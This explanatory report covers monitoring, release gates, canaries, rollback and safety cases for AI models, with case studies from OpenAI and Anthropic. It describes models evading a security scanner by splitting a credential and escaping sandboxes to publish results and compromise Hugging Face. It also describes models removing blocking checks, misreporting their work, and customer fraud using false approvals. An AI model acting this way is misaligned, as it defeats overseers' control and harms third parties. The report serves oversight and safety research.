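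OpenAI has announced LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. Other researchers use *importance sampling*, which searches more directly for inputs that lead to a rare output and then corrects the estimate for that search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this method in small models, with inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. Real customer traffic has no such defined distribution, which makes the correction harder.

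Rare failures can also come from random variation in the model's answers, even when the question is ordinary. A model might answer the same message safely 9,999 times and harmfully once, and a simulation that generates a single response per prefix will nearly always record that message as safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query without generating thousands of answers. The retailer could apply such a method to a few hundred of its most sensitive conversations.

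### Combining forecasts with red-teaming

The rate of attacker-caused failures in production is the share of conversations that contain the attack multiplied by the attack's success rate against the new model. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 of the retailer's old conversations contain a false approval, and the new model issues a refund in half of them. The simulation will forecast 10 improper refunds per 100,000 conversations. If the trick then spreads on social media and appears in 200 of every 100,000 conversations, there will be 100 improper refunds per 100,000, even though the model behaves exactly as it did in the simulation.

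Old conversations also contain only attacks that people wrote for the old model. If the new model refuses them all, the simulation will forecast no improper refunds, which will be accurate only until someone finds wording that works. The retailer needs red-teaming to look for that wording and estimate how often it succeeds.

A simulation, on the other hand, can find failures that nobody would think to look for. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator without any customer trying to make it do so, and a red team looking for dangerous answers would have had little reason to test its arithmetic. The simulation also shows how a fix affects honest customers. If the retailer's new model starts refusing ordinary returns because it treats genuine receipts as suspect, those refusals will appear in the replayed conversations.

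OpenAI uses *auditor agents* to find failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in live use. These are models, given a lot of computing power, that change a task and its surroundings until another model misbehaves. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When a finding reveals a gap in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test for later models. An auditor agent can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the agent creates the conditions itself. To estimate how common the failure is, the retailer would have to search its logs for customers who had created the same conditions by accident.

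## How should monitoring evidence change a release decision?

After the eleven refunds, the retailer wrote code that blocks any refund without a matching order. A month later, an analyst reading the logs finds customers attaching the same false approvals to claims on real orders past their return date. The code finds a matching order and allows the refund. The retailer can't block all late refunds, because shop supervisors approve some of them in writing. A new version of the assistant is due to ship in two weeks.

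### What a finding can change

The finding changes the *threat model*, the developer's account of who might attack the system, how, and with what result. The retailer had assumed attackers would be thieves who never bought anything. The threat model now has to include customers with real orders, and the order lookup no longer counts as protection against them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, also starts from threat models, each of which describes a route to severe harm and sets the capability level at which OpenAI requires safeguards. OpenAI treats past deployment as an important source of information about existing risks, but warns that for new kinds of risk, developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Monitoring can therefore reveal threats to add to the threat model, but a year of logs without incidents is a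 poor reason to remove one.

The test set changes too. The retailer adds false approvals on late orders, along with genuine approvals that the assistant should honour.

The pass threshold may have to move as well. Suppose the retailer will accept losses of up to *L* pounds a week from this fraud, and expects *N* attempts a week, with an average loss of *c* pounds from each success. The highest success rate it can accept is *L*/(*Nc*). When it planned the release, it expected 50 attempts a week and a loss of £100 from each success, and would accept £500 in weekly losses, so the threshold was 500/(50 × 100), or 10 per cent. The telemetry now shows 125 attempts a week, so the threshold falls to 4 per cent. A version that would have passed last month may now fail, even though the assistant is no worse. This calculation suits small losses that the retailer can absorb, but not a leak of the customer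 database, for which the retailer should want a control outside the model that doesn't depend on a success rate.

Finally, the finding can change the conditions of rollout. The retailer could ship on time but send every late refund above £20 to a human until it has a month of data on the new version.

### Comparing two releases

The testers try 400 false approvals on the current version and a different 400, drawn from the same pool, on the new one. Twelve succeed against the current version (3 per cent) and 20 against the new one (5 per cent). An approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

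(*p₂* − *p₁*) ± 1.96 √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*),

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *n* is the number of attacks on each version. This gives 2.0 ± 2.7 percentage points, or −0.7 to +4.7. The new version could be slightly safer than the current one or nearly five points worse, so the test neither shows a regression nor rules one out. With 120 and 200 successes in 4,000 attacks each, the rates are the same but the interval is +1.1 to +2.9, which does show a regression.

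The retailer's response to the smaller test should depend on where it puts the burden of proof. If its gate blocks a release only when the whole interval is above zero, the new version ships. Under that rule, the less the retailer tests, the less likely it is to block a worse version. With 400 attacks per version, the gate would block a release with a true rise from 3 to 5 per cent only about 30 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 1,500 attacks per version.

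A stricter gate requires the top of the interval to be below an agreed margin, say one percentage point. The new version is far from passing that gate. Even if both versions fail on exactly 3 per cent of attacks, the retailer needs about 4,600 attacks on each for an 80 per cent chance of passing. The retailer has also run too few attacks so far to show that even its current version meets the 4 per cent threshold, since 12 successes in 400 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent.

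Running the same 400 attacks on both versions usually gives more information for the same money, because neither version can be given harder attacks by chance. The formula above no longer applies, because it assumes independent samples. *McNemar's test* instead uses only the attacks that succeed against one version but not the other. If neither version is weaker overall, each of these attacks is equally likely to have succeeded against either one.

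Suppose 11 attacks succeed against both versions, one succeeds against only the current version and nine succeed against only the new one. The totals are still 12 and 20. Of the ten attacks that succeed against only one version, nine succeed against the new one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If only two attacks succeed against both versions, the same totals imply a split of 10 to 18, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The retailer therefore has to keep the result of each attack, because the totals are the same in both cases.

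Because the assistant's answers vary from run to run, the testers might run each of the 400 attacks ten times on each version. The 4,000 results for each version would not be independent. Garcia-Lorite and Merino estimate uncertainty in repeated runs with the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much the estimate varies between them. The retailer should draw whole attacks, keeping all ten runs of each together. Where variants of a tactic tend to succeed together, it should draw whole tactics instead.

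### When success rates are not comparable

This assumes that success means the same thing for both versions. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders from published red-teaming research to the same 1,040 answers from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, a spread almost three times the gap between the retailer's two versions.

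The choice of grader could reverse the comparison. With the HarmBench classifier, a widely used grader, the attack success rate was 4.4 per cent for Llama-2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama-3. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. A developer upgrading from Llama-2 to Llama-3 would have seen an improvement with the first grader and a regression with the second, although only the regression remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2 and 5.0 per cent).

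Some of the disagreement between graders is due to error. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool receives only the answer, so it can misclassify a refusal that mentions a bomb as harmful. Graders also disagree about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two graders flagged for violence and two others treated as parody.

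The eight graders agreed on most answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that the annotator counted as successes. The success rate also depends on the score threshold set for a single grader. With one judge model that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3 per cent if only a 5 counted.

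These figures come from two old models and one annotator. The retailer's rule, which counts a failure whenever the refund tool ran when it should not have, leaves much less room for interpretation. Still, if the retailer improves its grader, it should regrade the old version's stored answers before comparing them with the new version's. Wan and colleagues also recommend checking a grader against a small set of human labels and reporting the grader's instructions, version and cutoff.

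Changing the number of attempts can mislead just as badly. Say the testers tried each attack once on the old version and 5 per cent worked. With a faster tool, they now try each attack ten times on the new version and count it as successful if any attempt works. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the measured success rate will be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, which is five times the old version's rate even though the new version is safer. The testers can avoid this by rerunning the old version with ten attempts. They can also rerun it under the new conditions if they change the number of conversation turns or the model that writes the attacks.

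### Shadow runs, canaries and rollback

Even a well-designed comparison covers only the attacks that the testers already have. In a *shadow run*, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but customers see only the current version's answers. The new version's tool calls go to stand-ins for the real tools, so no money moves. This resembles deployment simulation, except that it uses today's requests, including any new attacks. As with replayed conversations, attackers don't see the new version's refusals, so they don't try to get around them.

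In a *canary release*, a small random share of users uses the new version. The other users stay on the current version and provide a comparison over the same days, so a Christmas rush affects both groups. The retailer should assign each account to a single group. Otherwise one persistent attacker could appear in both and make the comparison less reliable.

If a service handles a million conversations a day and a new version introduces a failure in one conversation in 20,000, the developer needs about 60,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, by the 3/*n* rule. A 1 per cent canary takes six days to reach that number and a full release takes less than an hour and a half, but about three users encounter the failure in both cases. But if the developer then needs two days to confirm the problem and withdraw the version, a full release causes about 100 more failures,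 while the canary causes about one.

A canary release is less informative about attacks, because few attackers will be in the 1 per cent and they may need weeks to find wording that works. The retailer should therefore raise the share in steps and keep monitoring after it reaches 100 per cent.

A *rollback trigger* is a condition, agreed before release, for returning users to the previous version. The retailer might choose three improper late refunds in a day, or a refusal rate for honest claims two percentage points above the comparison group's, and name the person who acts on it. Developers set triggers in advance because people who have just released something tend to explain away bad numbers.

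OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, it expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training and evaluation with tools for its stronger models, not public releases, but a release team could also stop work by default unless it can quickly show that the alert is false. This would be unworkable with a detector whose flags are nearly all false, so a developer has to reserve it for the most serious alerts. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

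Rolling back to the previous version can't recover a refund, unsend an email or erase a false note that the new version saved to memory. It also brings back any weaknesses the new version had fixed. The rollback mechanism may also fail when the developer needs it, so the developer should rehearse a rollback before relying on one. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions an incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

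OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best-documented case of limited release working as intended. OpenAI gave some of its own staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. For example, when a security scanner blocked it from using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Each step could pass inspection on its own, so the workaround was visible only in the full sequence of steps.

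OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. OpenAI gives no catch rates, so its account is stronger evidence that limited use finds problems than that the fixes were sufficient.

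### Harms that a canary cannot contain

One incident with the same model shows that limited access can still have permanent effects. OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to its internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the technique, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Nobody was hurt, but if the model had published instructions for a weapon, closing the page would not have stopped them from spreading either.

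A canary release, which goes to a small share of users first, limits harm when the harm is spread evenly across users. If one user can hurt thousands of people, that small share may be enough to cause widespread harm. For example, if 300 of a service's users would misuse a dangerous ability, a random 1 per cent of all users has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

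The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on severe harms that people would feel immediately or could not remedy. Models with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, need adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys them. Models with "Critical" capabilities, which could create new kinds of threat, also need safeguards during development. For risks like these, a developer can test safeguards with vetted testers and isolated systems. It should require the safeguards to pass before anyone else gets access, rather than rely on public use to find out whether they work.

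### Safety cases and their assumptions

A developer that makes frequent releases needs a *safety case* for each one, recording why it thought the release was safe, or it won't notice when one of the reasons stops being true. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two.

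The retailer might claim that false approvals on late orders will cost it no more than £500 a week, based on a test in which at most 4 per cent of attempts to get one succeeded. The £500 is 125 attempts a week multiplied by the 4 per cent success rate and a loss of £100 per false approval. The test supports only the success rate, while the other two numbers are assumptions that telemetry can show to be wrong. If attempts rise to 200 a week, the expected loss is £800 and the claim fails, even though the test result is still valid.

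Engineers of self-driving vehicles have a name for measurements that guard against this. A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Average customer satisfaction is not one for the retailer, because it could be excellent while fraud doubles. These would qualify:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold for review |
|---|---|---|
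| At most 125 false approvals a week | Confirmed attempts, including failed ones | More than 125 in a week |
| The average improper refund is £100 | Average over the last 50 cases | More than £100 |
| A human sees every late refund above £20 | Such refunds with no record of human review | One |

The first indicator can give a warning before losses occur because it also counts failed attempts. The last indicator has a threshold of one because a single case proves that the control can fail.

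UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes them as linking the safety case to information from the running system, and notes that a change in the environment can weaken an argument by breaking a design assumption. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of slides on the standard, suggests checking whether the case's assumptions are true and whether field data look as expected.

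*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) goes further by linking safety measurements to the risk model behind the safety case, so that engineers can revise the estimated risk as operating data come in. Safety engineers call this *dynamic assurance*. The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. The retailer's equivalent would be to recompute the £500 every week.

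Harm from an AI system is harder to predict than harm from a taxiing aircraft, which has a known route and no opponent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that the opaque workings and open-ended uses of advanced AI make it particularly hard to predict how it might cause harm. For example, an attacker could invent a fraud unrelated to late orders, which would leave every indicator in the table unchanged. SPIs are therefore good at detecting the failure of an assumption that somebody wrote down, but ordinary monitoring still has to look for other failures. The same paper lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question for further research.

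### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this kind of argument during training, before release. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

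The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes OpenAI's proposed guidelines, which include tamper-proof records of agents' activity, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work stops, and live monitoring that can pause a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the same proposal, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any one could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

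The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closer to a release gate. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. By then, OpenAI had added safety cases to the process.

Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will check whether training encouraged such subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

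Telemetry is most directly relevant to the claim that models did not attempt subversion during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute that claim. A log without attempts supports it only if the claim about detection is also true, because if models could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, the log would look the same whether or not they had tried.

### Urgent patches and full releases

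A full review may take too long when an attack is in progress. Suppose 125 people a week try a new trick that works half the time and gets them £100 when it does. The retailer would lose about £900 a day, or £9,000 during a ten-day evaluation of the fix. But a hasty filter that wrongly refused 1 per cent of 2,000 honest claims a day would turn away 20 customers. The quickest safe response may be to send all late refunds to staff for a few days, which needs hardly any testing because it only removes an ability from the assistant.

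When the retailer does have a patch ready, it can run fewer tests than for a new model, as long as the patch only narrows what the assistant will do. A reasonable minimum for each would be:

| Check | Urgent safeguard patch | Full model release |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | The new attack, its variants, and regression tests for the parts that changed | The whole regression suite |
| Unfamiliar attacks | A short attempt to get round the patch | Held-out tests and fresh red-teaming |
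| Honest use | Recent harmless requests that resemble the attack | Deployment simulation and a shadow run |
| Safety case | The assumption that failed and any claim that relies on it | Every claim |
| Rollout | A brief canary and a rehearsed rollback | Larger shares of users over days or weeks |

Even a small change should not use the patch column if it loosens a safeguard, as Anthropic's update to its biology classifiers did, or adds a tool or permission. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a similar rule at OpenAI, which must revise its safety report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

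Small rises in the refusal rate for honest claims can add up over several patches. The retailer should therefore use a fixed baseline, as in ReSI, and compare each patched version with the last fully evaluated version. It should also set a deadline for each patch to pass the remaining tests or be removed.

### Gates under commercial pressure

Gates like these constrain only developers that want to be constrained. The people who set the threshold often work for the company that loses money when a release fails the gate, and they can weaken the threshold without openly lowering it. They can pick the most lenient grader, run too few attacks to show a regression, train the model on the test cases, or keep retesting until it passes. If an unsafe version has a 10 per cent chance of passing a noisy gate, five tries give it a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once.

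DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, provides some evidence of such pressure. According to the report, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies. A spokesman said that OpenAI takes such reports seriously and recognises a need to move faster on security.

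The *Preparedness Framework* even allows OpenAI to lower its requirements. AiNews quotes a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, argues more broadly in the essay reported by Tom's Hardware that fixing problems only as they emerge guarantees failures. His criticism applies partly to the feedback loop itself, and it is strongest for harms that a developer cannot undo.

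The usual reply is that a developer can fix the threshold, the grader, the number of attempts and the number of retests before anyone sees a result, and give the veto to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. Thresholds do sometimes need to change, as the retailer's did when attempts rose from 50 to 125 a week, but the reason for the change should exist before the candidate's results come in. A team that first argues for a 6 per cent threshold on the day its release scores 5.5 per cent has probably been influenced by the score. OpenAI's proposal would make the veto somewhat more independent by giving it to several managers and including safety in their performance reviews, but they all still work for OpenAI.

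Companies do sometimes hold back a product, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without permission. This release gate compared the new model with the previous version, and it worked. However, the previous version was less than a month old, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the new one would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only a safety test.

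Outside checks would be more convincing, but so far they are limited. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

OpenAI has also proposed shared standards, so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage to careless ones. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set capability level. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. The levels would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare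 between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's own values, because they come from its internal code.

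## What did developers change after failures in use?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several failures that their tests missed. Some reached the public through ChatGPT or Claude, and others happened inside OpenAI while staff were using, testing or training unreleased models. The accounts are fairly detailed about what went wrong and what each company changed, but contain much less evidence that the changes worked.

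### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

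OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, and this took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The first fix came about two days after the full release, and the complete fix about four days after.

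The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual behaviour tests gave generally good results. In an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

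The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. If the retailer's assistant approved every refund, customers would rate it highly. A canary release, likewise, can reveal a failure only if the developer tracks a metric that gets worse when the failure happens.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. A more important change, which would have altered the April decision, was its promise to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.

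There is little evidence that the rule works. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched in August, was less sycophantic and gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 was a new model with new training, so it might have improved under the old release rules too. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly over its honesty, is the kind of decision the rule calls for. So much had changed at OpenAI by then, though, that a promise from 2025 may have had little to do with the cancellation.

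### Tests for emotional reliance and mental health

The rollback also made OpenAI recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. Its release tests did not yet reflect this shift in ordinary use. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but acknowledged in May that this work was not yet part of its release process.

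Almost six months later, on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that baseline tests for every future model would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. The baseline tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not identify a single first signal for this case, so the exact response time is unknown, but GPT-5 came out between May and October without the new tests.

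OpenAI later tested the 15 August version of GPT-5, which gave acceptable answers in 27.3 per cent of the mental health cases and 50.7 per cent of the emotional reliance cases (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). An updated version, released on 3 October after work with more than 170 clinicians, scored 92.6 and 97.6 per cent.

These gains probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. It also measured the change in two other ways:

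| Area | Failures on hard test cases, August to October (%) | Estimated fall in failures in live use (%) | Fall in failures compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73 → 8 | 65 | 39 |
| Emotional reliance | 50 → 3 | About 80 | 42 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23 → 9 | 65 | 52 |

In the first row, failures fell by about 89 per cent on the test cases but by only 65 per cent in live use. The clinicians used an older model for comparison, so their figures don't contradict the others. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of answers, which limits how precise any such score can be.

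The live figures are the most relevant of the three, but they are hard to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because these messages are so rare, a small change in the detector can noticeably change the estimate. OpenAI made all these measurements itself and warns that later ones may not be comparable.

The October version did slightly worse on a few other tests. For example, its rate of false answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49 to 52 per cent. A difference that small may be noise, but it is a reason to run the whole test suite after a targeted fix.

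OpenAI's models still had plenty of room for improvement after the new tests were introduced. In 2026, OpenAI tried giving its models short summaries of safety-relevant context, and GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases.

### Three faults in the service behind Claude

A release can go wrong without any change to the model. In August 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the following dates:

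| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August | 2 September |
| A flaw in how the software chose the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

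The postmortem gives two dates for the start of the third fault. The fix for the first fault reached all of Anthropic's own platform only on 16 September.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. By then, a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests across servers had made the misrouting much worse. The misrouting affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

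The reports were also contradictory. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too, so a few people got many bad answers while most saw nothing unusual. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic had the checks a careful developer would have, including benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. It says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that the average decline was also too small for a benchmark to detect reliably. Suppose Claude normally gets 80 per cent of a 1,000-question benchmark right, and misrouting a question lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. With 0.8 per cent of questions misrouted, the expected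 score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even in the worst hour the expected fall would be only 3.2 points, and to detect it the engineers would have had to run the benchmark on the live servers during that hour.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it often kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The third fault was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

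That fault also came from an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because its software occasionally dropped the most probable next token. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper error. Developers should therefore test a system as carefully after removing an old patch as after adding a new one.

Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working setups from broken ones. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service. This partly avoids the privacy problem, because engineers can send their own prompts through the same servers as customers and read every answer. For bugs that only customers encounter, Anthropic plans tools that make user feedback easier to investigate without weakening privacy.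 The engineers needed to know which type of server had handled each request. Logging the model version and system prompt would have helped little, since neither had changed.

Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, the day it published the postmortem, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The postmortem therefore contains no results from the new checks.

### Internal use of a long-running model

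The two 2025 failures that developers fixed fastest were in public products, where millions of users could report them. OpenAI found the next failure while its own staff were using a model that could work alone for very long periods. As the previous section described, it paused their access, built tests and a monitor from the incidents, and then restored limited access. OpenAI does not date the first incident or the pause, but the model had been back in use for several weeks when it published its post on 20 July 2026.

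The existing release tests had missed the problem because they were designed for shorter tasks. When earlier models hit a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, whereas this one often kept trying. A test that ended after a few steps would have recorded both as safe.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often. That is sensible, but it may also cause the monitor to miss more problems.

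OpenAI reports that when the model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in later use. This is the most direct support for the feedback loop in any of these cases, but OpenAI gives no figures for either improvement. It also acknowledges that the replay it used to check the monitor is limited, since the model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions exactly.

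### Monitoring and isolation after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so the test could measure their full ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

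*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own report on the incident. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An internal service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat this as a security incident the next day. Neither date marks the discovery that models had reached Hugging Face.

The first signal was a broken service, even though OpenAI already monitored some of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on staff use of its frontier models, which it considered the highest risks. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. That gap may explain why no monitor gave the first warning, although the post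 does not make the connection.

OpenAI first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI then required monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Under the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of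 its research environment, so that a single compromised job or service should no longer be enough to give a model internet access.

On 20 September, soon after these changes, an agent in a training run used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

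In July the first sign of trouble was a failing service, but in September a monitor raised the alarm within minutes. This is the clearest evidence in any of the cases that a process change worked. However, the isolation failed again, despite a summer spent strengthening it. The response also looks slow. If the alert counted as critical, the teams missed OpenAI's own 30-minute deadline for such alerts by about two hours.

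OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent blocks on internet access. In November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes. Every job receives an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once somebody cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Each research job that involves an agent must also have an approved safety case.

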